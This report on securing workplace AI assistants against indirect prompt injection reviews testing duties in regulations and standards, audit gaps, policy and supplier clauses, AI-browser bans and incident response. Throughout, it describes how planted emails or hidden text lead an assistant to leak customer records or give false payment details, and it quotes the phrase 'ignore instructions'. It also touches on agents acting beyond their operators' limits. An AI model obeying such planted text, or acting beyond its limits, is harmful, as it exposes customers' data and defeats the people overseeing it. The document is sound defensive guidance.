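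DORA requires the most demanding tests. At least once a year, all but the smallest financial firms must test every system that supports a critical or important function. Firms that regulators select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. One team studies who is likely to attack the firm and how, and another imitates those attackers against the live systems without most of the staff knowing. The EU's detailed rules require the active attack to last at least twelve weeks, and the test can include suppliers' systems.

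The hostile transfer that Blue41 sent to a Bunq customer would suit a test like this, because it uses the bank's real payment route and needs no special access. A red team might choose it, but the test would also comply if the team spent its twelve weeks on stolen passwords and the payment system instead. The regulator then attests that the firm carried out the test properly, whether or not the red team got in. A bank may also decide that its chat assistant doesn't support a critical function, which would exclude the assistant from the yearly tests as well.

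The law most likely to bind the invented firm is the GDPR. Article 32 requires organisations to have a process for regularly testing whether their security measures work, to a degree that suits the risk, but gives no further detail. A regulator is most likely to apply it after a loss. A firm that had given an assistant its customer records and never tested the assistant would then find that hard to defend.

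### The documents that name the attack

NIST's AI 600-1 describes attackers who plant instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve. It recommends red teaming to assess resistance to several kinds of attack, including prompt injection. It doesn't specify how many attacks to try or where to plant them, so a firm that follows it has to design the test itself.

AI 100-2 is mainly useful for its vocabulary. According to the OECD, it covers direct and indirect prompt injection and the security of agents, and pairs each category of attack with countermeasures and their limits. A firm and its supplier can use it to agree on what "prompt injection" means, which helps if one of them is thinking only of what users type.

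On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft that builds on this series under the same title, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), numbered SP 2400-102. In its announcement, NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agents. It adds a separate index of these attacks so that other documents can refer to specific ones. The public can comment until 18 December, and the 2025 edition remains the finished version until NIST completes the new one. As a taxonomy, the draft doesn't require anyone to test, but it is meant to inform later standards and practice guides, so it may eventually affect what auditors look for.

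MITRE ATLAS also lists indirect prompt injection as a separate technique. Testers can use ATLAS to check that they haven't missed a type of attack. Suppliers sometimes advertise that their testing "maps to ATLAS", which means they have labelled their attacks with its categories, but they can use a category's label after a single weak attempt.

The ETSI standard is the strongest of the AI documents for the firm's purposes. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the reasons AI needs its own security requirements. Under the standard, an organisation "shall" test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support, and should use independent testers with skills relevant to AI. The requirements began as a UK government code of practice in January 2025, became TS 104 223 that spring, and have been a European Standard since the following winter. A supplier that cites TS 104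 223 is using the older version. The newer version still leaves the supplier and customer to decide what counts as an adequate test.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and its list of controls includes defining how to verify those systems and by what criteria. Certification covers how the organisation manages AI. A supplier's certificate therefore gives a firm some evidence of the supplier's documentation and practices, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tested the assistant for indirect prompt injection.

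### What NIST has not finished

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST has renamed its project pages but left older documents unchanged, so a search for its work may need both terms.

#### The Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), goes through the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework one by one and notes what AI changes about each. The only full version is still a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST's page for the profile, headed *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its current status as "Reviewing Comments".

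Several of the draft's notes would help the firm. One warns that agents may have access to data or tools that their users lack, which was the fault in the firm's general account. Another says that the effect of changing a model can be impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result, which supports retesting after every model update. The draft also advises security teams to read AI research, because new prompt injection techniques tend to appear there before the usual security sources cover them.

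The row on security tests is much less helpful. Its general column mentions AI red teaming and joint testing with suppliers, but the only advice in the column on securing AI systems is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". The row has the last of the three priority levels, though NIST calls this level "foundational" and says it doesn't mean unimportant.

The phrase recurs throughout the draft, and people objected to it. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, summarises the dispute, drawing on more than 1,400 comments. Some commenters argued that language models bring risks, including prompt attacks, that "exceed standard controls". They wanted minimum standards for things such as monitoring data and agents' privileges. But participants in the Profile's development had consistently urged NIST to build on existing practice rather than create something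 new for AI.

NIST proposed two replacement definitions for the phrase. The longer one would have included a reminder for organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, their integrations and their "output and action channels", which a tester would call sinks. NIST preferred the shorter one, which would change the phrase to "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified" and define it to mean that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient, within acceptable risk.

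For many controls this is right. NIST gives the example of encrypting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which is no different from encrypting any other stored data. The firm's most effective repair, removing the permission to send mail, was also standard practice. Testing is different, because an ordinary penetration test can easily miss a hostile email. If the new wording ends up in the row on security tests, readers will wrongly conclude that AI doesn't change how they should test. NIST may well rewrite the row before then. It held another session on agents in May, and *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists AI attack surfaces among the main themes of an earlier meeting.

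#### The control overlays

The control overlays could do more, because they are meant to be specific. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with added guidance, tailored from a standard starting set. NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, is the basis of security requirements for US federal agencies. Its penetration testing control, CA-8, leaves blanks for how often to test and which systems to test. An overlay for assistants could fill in those blanks and require the tester to plant text in every source an outsider can write to.

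No such overlay exists yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists planned overlays for assistants, single agents, groups of agents and developers. The project's acronym changed from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026. Its only draft so far is an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. ExecutiveGov reports that one example in the concept paper is an enterprise copilot that does jobs such as creating calendar entries, so the agent overlay should suit the firm when it arrives.

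#### The practices for agent incidents

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices. It mostly covers agents that go wrong for reasons other than prompt injection. It is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it.

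An assistant that leaks records because of a planted email is following an adversary's direction, so the leak appears to fall outside the definition. Ordinary guidance on security incidents still covers it. The distinction between a misbehaving agent and a hijacked one is sensible, but investigators may not know at first which they are dealing with. A company that adopts this definition for its own reporting should make sure that hijackings still get reported.

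### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only law in the table written for AI. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Its examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but not prompt injection. That omission matters less than it would in a general duty to test, because an instruction hidden in a CV is clearly an outsider's attempt to alter an output.

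Article 9's testing rule suits indirect prompt injection unusually well. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must test it before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. Probabilistic thresholds fit an attack that works only some of the time, and setting them in advance stops a provider from picking a pass mark after seeing the results. The thresholds must be appropriate to the system's purpose, but the provider chooses both the thresholds and the attacks used in testing. A provider could set a threshold of less than 1 percent for attack success and measure it with a static attack set.

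The Act's categories only loosely match the danger from injection. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the recruiter's CV tool would almost certainly count as high-risk. The firm's assistant, which reads email and looks up customers, is not on the list, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it even if it could send every customer's record to a stranger. The main duties fall on the provider. The recruiter who buys the CV tool must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the tool, but Article 15 doesn't require the recruiter to commission a penetration test.

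The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Those for Annex III were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The regulation's preamble blames late technical standards, among other things, for making compliance harder than expected. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as the regulation is also known, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

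- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, listed in Annex I.

Older guides that give August 2026 or August 2027 for these rules are out of date. The 2024 text largely exempted systems that were already on the market when the high-risk rules took effect, unless their design later changed significantly. A recruiter's existing CV tool may therefore not have to comply on the first day.

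Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had to carry out adversarial testing, and enforcement began a year later. The requirement concerns the model and the largest risks it poses to society. An assistant that a supplier builds on the model is a different system, with its own tools and permissions.

### Whether general duties are enough

One view is that none of this is a gap, because a duty to assess all software that handles an organisation's information already covers assistants. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't have a clause for every known attack, but organisations are still supposed to deal with the ones that threaten them. A standard that named them all would be long and soon out of date. New rules also cost money, and a firm that spends its budget matching its controls to five overlapping AI documents may have less left for testing.

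The opposing view is that organisations don't test what nobody has named. Even when a standard requires them to test "all systems", someone has to write a scope, and people write scopes from the systems and flaws they already know. Because PCI DSS names SQL injection, testers look for it and assessors expect to see it in the report. Nothing similarly prompts them to check how an assistant handles a hostile email. A count of certified organisations with untested assistants would show how serious this is, but so far the argument rests on how testers work. It is still plausible, given cirosec's warning that many organisations don't know which AI features are switched on.

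Critics add that no document sets the attacker's effort, the number of attempts or an acceptable success rate. They are nearly right, since no document in the table gives a minimum number of attempts or a maximum success rate for injection against an assistant. The AI Act requires a threshold but does not specify one. DORA does set a minimum effort of twelve weeks, but this covers a whole financial firm, and the red team may not test an assistant at all.

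The omission makes claims of compliance hard to compare. Suppose two suppliers both truthfully say they tested their assistants before deployment, as the ETSI standard requires. One sent 20 known attacks once each, and the other sent 300 varied attacks that its testers had adapted to the product. No attack succeeded in either test. Even if every attempt was independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 14 percent for the first supplier and about 1 percent for the second.

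A universal pass mark would probably be a mistake, though. Suppliers would have an incentive to test with weak attacks to meet it, and the choice of attacks made a large difference in CAISI's experiment. A single acceptable rate of successful attacks also couldn't suit both an attack that spoils a summary and one that steals a customer database. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, an approach that fits poorly with a certificate based on a single score.

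Standards would be more useful if they set a minimum for the test itself. They could require an attempted attack through every source that outsiders can write to, direct checks on the controls around the model, and a report that gives the number of distinct attacks, tries and rounds of revision, along with anything left untested. Standards bodies could draw on OWASP's procedures, which already contain much of this.

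### An audit that the firm passes

Suppose the firm had never made its inventory or its table of paths. The assistant still reads email from strangers, searches every customer's record and sends mail without anyone's approval. The firm holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and an auditor comes for the yearly check.

| What the auditor requests | What the firm produces | Why the mailbox path is missing |
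|---|---|---|
| The scope of the certificate | Office systems and customer data | The assistant is in scope, but nobody has listed what it reads |
| The risk register | Sixty risks, including "unauthorised access to customer records" | That entry covers stolen passwords and dishonest staff |
| Evidence of security testing | A penetration test of the firm's network, website and the assistant's chat box | The tester typed attacks into the chat and sent no email |
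| Evidence of repairs | Eleven findings, all closed on time | None concerns email, because nobody tested it |
| Checks on the supplier | The supplier's ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates | They cover how the supplier manages its work, not what this firm lets the assistant do |

All of these documents are genuine. The register has owners and dates, and the test report comes from a reputable company and includes a section on AI. The auditor's job is to check that the firm follows a sound process and to look at a sample of the results, not to repeat the risk assessment or the penetration test. The firm therefore keeps its certificate even though a stranger can still take its customer records with one email.

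The auditor could have caught this under the existing standard. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a new risk assessment after a significant change, and giving software access to every customer's record is one. An auditor who knew about indirect prompt injection could have asked for the assessment from the week the firm switched the assistant on. If there was none, the auditor could have recorded a nonconformity (a failure to meet the standard), and the firm would have had to correct it. Whether anyone enforces this requirement therefore depends on what the auditor knows.

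Auditing against EN 304 223 as well would make a test for indirect prompt injection more likely, because the standard names the attack in its introduction and requires a test before deployment. The firm could still offer the chat-box test as evidence, and the standard doesn't clearly rule that out. It would be better for the auditor to request a log entry showing that the assistant read a hostile email the tester sent from outside the firm.

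## Writing AI assistants into security policy and supplier contracts

In the audit example, none of the firm's policies required anyone to list what the assistant reads or to test it with a hostile email, so the firm has to add these tasks to its policies. The parts of this work that only the supplier can do belong in the contract.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks instead of writing a separate AI policy. This makes sense because whoever approves a software update follows the change policy and may never read one about AI.

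### Clauses that someone can check

Seven of the firm's policies need new clauses: acceptable use, access control, change management, approval of connectors, logging, incident response and staff training. A good clause lets an outsider check whether people followed it. For three of these policies, the table compares a clause that meets this standard with one that doesn't.

| Policy | Vague clause | Clause that someone can check | How to check it |
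|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | "Assistants must have appropriate access." | "The assistant searches with the permissions of the employee who asked. It cannot send mail. The sales director approves any exception in writing, with an end date." | Ask it for a colleague's customer record and ask it to send a message |
| Change management | "We review significant changes to AI systems." | "Staff get no new model, tool, source or memory until it passes the tests for that kind of change. If the supplier makes a change without notice, we run the tests within two working days of finding out." | Compare the dates of changes with the dates of tests |
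| Logging | "We log and monitor assistants' activity." | "For each request we keep the full text the model received, the source of each part, every tool call and result, any approval, and the reply, for 12 months. The assistant cannot alter the log." | Pick a request from last month and reconstruct it |

The logging clause is the most demanding. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging prompts, tool calls, approvals and the data sources an assistant used. The firm also needs to log the text of the emails and files the assistant read, because the employee's prompt would show only "Summarise this morning's email". The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such logs grow large and repetitive. It recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. The firm's log will contain customers' emails, so few people should be able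 to read it and no assistant should be able to search it.

It is better to write clauses that maintain the boundaries in the risk register, because a clause can be easy to check and still provide little protection. For example, a firm could comply with "every incoming email passes through an injection filter" while its assistant could still send the customer list to anyone.

The acceptable use policy should name the approved assistants and the tasks each may do. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping the tasks specific, since an assistant that summarises approved documents carries less risk than one with access to everything. The policy should also forbid staff to tell an assistant to do whatever a message says, and require them to confirm new bank details by phone.

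The Isle of Man guidance recommends restricting who can enable connectors and keeping an inventory of them. The firm can enforce the restriction by switching off employees' ability to add connectors and giving it to two named administrators. Each request for a connector should state who can write to the new source, what the assistant could do through it and who owns it. Approvals also need an expiry date. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when the agent goes live. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

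Official advice on training fits direct injection better than indirect. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises staff to look for warning signs such as a request to "ignore instructions", but employees can't spot text that is invisible or sits in an email they never open. Its advice to treat the assistant's output as untrusted is more useful against indirect injection. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends training by role, with AI scenarios that staff may meet in their work. At the firm, salespeople could practise on a saved draft that contains a customer record nobody asked for, and the accounts team could practise on an answer with a false account number.

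### Who owns the risk

If a planted email leads an assistant to leak a firm's data, the model developer, the assistant's supplier and the firm can each plausibly blame the other two. The developer's model followed the instructions in the email, the supplier's software ran the tool call, and the firm gave the assistant access to the records.

The UK government's *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, makes both the creators and the users of these systems responsible for evaluating them, but it does not divide the tasks between them. A practical rule is to give each task to whoever can carry it out. Only the model maker can retrain the model. The supplier controls the standing instructions, the filters and the code that runs tool calls, while the firm controls what it connects to the assistant and which permissions it grants.

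The residual risk stays with the firm. A supplier can promise compensation, but it can't decide for the firm whether to risk exposing customer records. Within the firm, the sales director, who signed the risk acceptance, owns that risk.

According to CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can shut it down. Greenberg adds that they should do so before connecting the agent to real systems or data. The firm could have the security manager approve access and review incidents, and the IT team do the monitoring. Whoever is on duty in the IT team should be able to shut the assistant down without the sales director's permission, because a customer list can be stolen while someone is trying to reach the director.

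### What to ask a supplier for

| Request | What the supplier can reasonably refuse | What it should offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports for the finished product, with the version, routes, distinct attacks, attempts, rounds of revision and success rate for each goal | Working attack text and other customers' results | A description of the attacks by type, or the full report to read under a confidentiality agreement |
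| Notice before it changes the model, standing instructions, tools or filters | A veto over updates, or a delay to an urgent security fix | Early access on a test account, and notice on the same day for urgent fixes |
| The right to test, including forbidden tool calls sent directly to the access controls | Tests that could reach other customers or overload the service | A separate test area with the same settings, and written permission |
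| Logs of everything the model received and did for the firm | Other customers' data, its detection rules, and model reasoning that the model maker doesn't release | An export of the firm's own inputs, tool calls and results, within hours during an incident |
| A route for reporting flaws, and notice of flaws that others report | A fixed repair date for every flaw, or publication before a repair is ready | A named contact, a reply within two working days and a way to switch off the affected feature |

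Notice of model changes matters because, as *AI Insights* warns, tests and safeguards are "rarely fully transferable" between model versions or vendors. A filter that the supplier tuned for last year's model may therefore work less well with this year's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends having a way to return to an earlier version known to behave well. The firm should ask for this option, though a supplier that runs one shared service may be unable to keep old models for long.

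The supplier should also refuse to guarantee that no injection will ever succeed, because nobody can yet keep that promise. But the firm can reasonably ask for guarantees about deterministic controls, such as "the assistant cannot send mail while this setting is off".

A firm of 400 people may have little power to negotiate with a large supplier. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), quotes an interviewee at a medium-sized business that adopted a customer records system with no multi-factor login, even though the interviewee had raised the problem beforehand. Many buyers never raise such problems. Only 15 percent of businesses formally review the security risks from their immediate suppliers, although 48 percent of those with 250 or more employees do.

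A firm that can't change the contract can still limit what it connects to the assistant. If the supplier won't provide logs, the firm couldn't investigate a leak properly, so it should keep customer records away from the assistant. If the supplier won't give notice of model changes, the firm can run its weekly tests more often. The sales director should see a list of the supplier's refusals before signing the risk acceptance, because each one adds to the residual risk.

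### Ban, restrict or allow

Some products are risky enough that the firm must decide whether staff may use them at all. The hardest current case is the AI browser, a web browser with a built-in assistant that reads pages and can act on sites where the employee has logged in. It can access private data, read text written by strangers and send data out, all without anyone approving a connector.

In late 2025, analysts at the advisory company Gartner wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Besides indirect prompt injection, Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists among their reasons wrong purchases, passwords lost to phishing sites, company data sent to outside AI services, and employees who have the browser complete their security training for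 them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that many of these browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could hijack the assistant and then use an unpatched flaw to take over the whole browser. A ban also costs little, and the firm can enforce it on its own computers by blocking installation.

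Leading models have become much harder to hijack in a browser since Gartner gave this advice, so prompt injection is now a weaker reason to follow it. But better models don't fix late patches or stop company data from going to an outside service.

Opponents of a ban argue that it leads employees to hide their use. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the advice futile because the technology is already everywhere in companies. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies", and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser. If an employee moves the work to a personal laptop, the firm's data ends up on a device where the firm has no logs and can't shut anything down. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* describes employees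 already running agents at work without a security review. But none of these sources measures whether bans increase hidden use, and staff also use unapproved tools where no rule exists. The objection is strongest where the employer bans a useful product and offers no alternative.

The second policy is to restrict AI browsers to low-value data. Its main advantage is that it limits the harm whatever the model does. Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’* reports a similar fallback from Gartner, that employees who use the browser's assistant should have no highly sensitive data active in the tab. This rule is weak because people are busy and someone will forget which tabs are open. The firm can strengthen it by blocking the AI browser from its mail and customer systems, so that employees have nothing sensitive to leave open.

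The third policy is to allow the browser and monitor it. Staff then use a product that the firm has chosen and can keep patched, and the firm learns what they use it for and how often hostile pages reach the browser. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says such oversight may include live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour, logs, and a way to interrupt the agent. This policy suits an organisation that has security staff on duty at all hours and uses the browser for tasks it can reverse. It does not suit work with customer records, because an alert would come too late.

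Restricting AI browsers seems best for the invented firm. Staff could use one approved AI browser for public research, with the firm's own systems blocked. The accounts team, which uses online banking, would not have the browser. The firm should review the decision every six months, since the products and the attacks are changing quickly.

### OWASP's maturity framework

An organisation with thirty assistants needs a quicker way to decide which of them it can handle. In June 2026 OWASP published a framework for this in its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The framework compares the type of agent with how well the organisation governs it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

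The first of the six types, AT0, is AI that staff use without the organisation's knowledge. AT1 covers assistants that a vendor fully controls, and AT2 covers AI platforms that work on the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code. AT3 covers agents that employees assemble without programming, AT4 covers agents that write and run code, and AT5 covers agents that the organisation builds itself.

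Governance has four levels:

- Level 0: the organisation has no policy for agents and keeps few logs.
- Level 1: it runs pilot projects under general AI rules, without defined limits on what the agents may decide.
- Level 2: it has formal policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitors only periodically.
- Level 3: it monitors continuously, software enforces its policies, and it can halt agents at once.

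A chart marks each combination green, yellow or red. If governance is too weak for the agent, the organisation can add controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough. The firm did the second when it removed the assistant's permission to send mail. Its assistant is probably AT2, and the firm's governance would be roughly Level 2 with the new clauses in force.

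The framework exposes mismatches well, such as a coding agent in a company that has no AI policy. It is less useful for judging one assistant, because the types depend mostly on who built the agent and whether it runs code. The firm's assistant was AT2 when it could email every customer's record to a stranger, and it is still AT2 now that it can only save drafts. Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, also criticizes the framework for leaving out who validated the claimed level. A supplier or department that claims Level 2 should therefore show evidence, such as the latest test report and the signed acceptance of risk.

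### How many organisations check their assistants

Ariel Fogel, who presented the framework, said that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. The best available surveys give very different impressions of how far behind governance is.

| | World Economic Forum | DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| Sponsor | The Forum, with the consultancy Accenture | The UK government |
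| Sample | 804 executives, academics and other leaders in 92 countries | 2,112 UK businesses, chosen at random |
| Main result | 64% have a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% | 24% of businesses that use, are adopting or are considering AI have security practices for it |

The 64 percent in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) consists of 40 percent that review their tools periodically and 24 percent that do so only once. ACCA's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* gives the sample size, and TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks* describes Accenture's part. In the survey Ipsos conducted for DSIT, another 38 percent of the AI group planned to introduce security practices within a year, and 31 percent had no such plans.

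Much of the gap comes from differences between the samples. The Forum's respondents were senior people, many of whom lead security work, while DSIT's results are weighted to represent all UK businesses that have staff and use some IT, most of which are tiny. DSIT's figure is the better guide to ordinary businesses, although its interviews ended in December 2025 and practice may have improved since. The Forum's figure is probably closer to what large organisations say about themselves.

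Neither figure measures how many organisations have tested an assistant for indirect prompt injection. An organisation that only read a supplier's security questionnaire could truthfully report having "a process to assess" the tool. The share that have tested their assistant with a hostile email is probably much smaller than either figure.

### When someone suspects an injection

In May 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to make sure their incident plans cover agents that fail, are misused or get out of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. DSIT found that 76 percent of large businesses have a formal incident plan, but staff won't learn what to do about a hijacked assistant from a plan written for viruses and stolen passwords.

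Suppose a salesperson at the firm opens a draft to one customer and finds another customer's balance in it. They call the number from their training, and the IT team takes these steps:

1. Stop the assistant. The team ends any running tasks and suspends the assistant for everyone, because the planted text may be in a shared source. If that isn't enough, it cuts the assistant's network access. Nobody should ask the assistant what happened, since it could read the planted text again and give a false account.
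2. Revoke its credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists the kinds to consider: API keys and SSH keys, which software uses to log in, OAuth grants, which let one application use another on someone's behalf, and sessions that are still open.
3. Keep the full input and tool log. The team exports its own copy and asks the supplier to preserve the rest before anyone deletes an email or tidies a folder.
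4. Find the planted content. Starting from the unwanted draft, an investigator works back through everything the model had read by then. Hidden text may appear only in a message's underlying code. The investigator saves a copy where no assistant can read it, then removes the original from the mailbox or drive and from the search index. Pasting the text into a support ticket could start the attack again if an assistant reads the tickets.
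5. Check whose assistants also read it. The retrieval log shows which other sessions received the same file or record, and a search of the mail system finds similar messages to colleagues. For each affected employee, the team checks drafts, web requests and answers on the screen.

The first two steps come before collecting evidence because data may still be leaving. They shouldn't destroy evidence, so the firm needs to know in advance whether suspending the assistant erases its session history.

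The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also includes an access review and communication in the response. The firm has to tell employees who may have acted on a false answer, and any customers whose data left the firm. It should involve its lawyers on the first day, because data protection law sets short deadlines for reporting a breach.

Sometimes the investigator will find no planted text, and the assistant may have confused two customers. The first three steps are still right, because nobody could have known that at the start. The sales director decides when to put the assistant back into use. If the team found the cause, the tester repeats the attack against the repaired path before that happens. If the team didn't find the cause, the assistant can be put back into use without access to customer records.

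The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing these procedures before an incident. The security manager could send a harmless marked email to a test account on a Friday afternoon, report a suspicious draft and time each step. If the supplier takes three days to hand over its log, the firm should renegotiate that term or reduce what the assistant can read.
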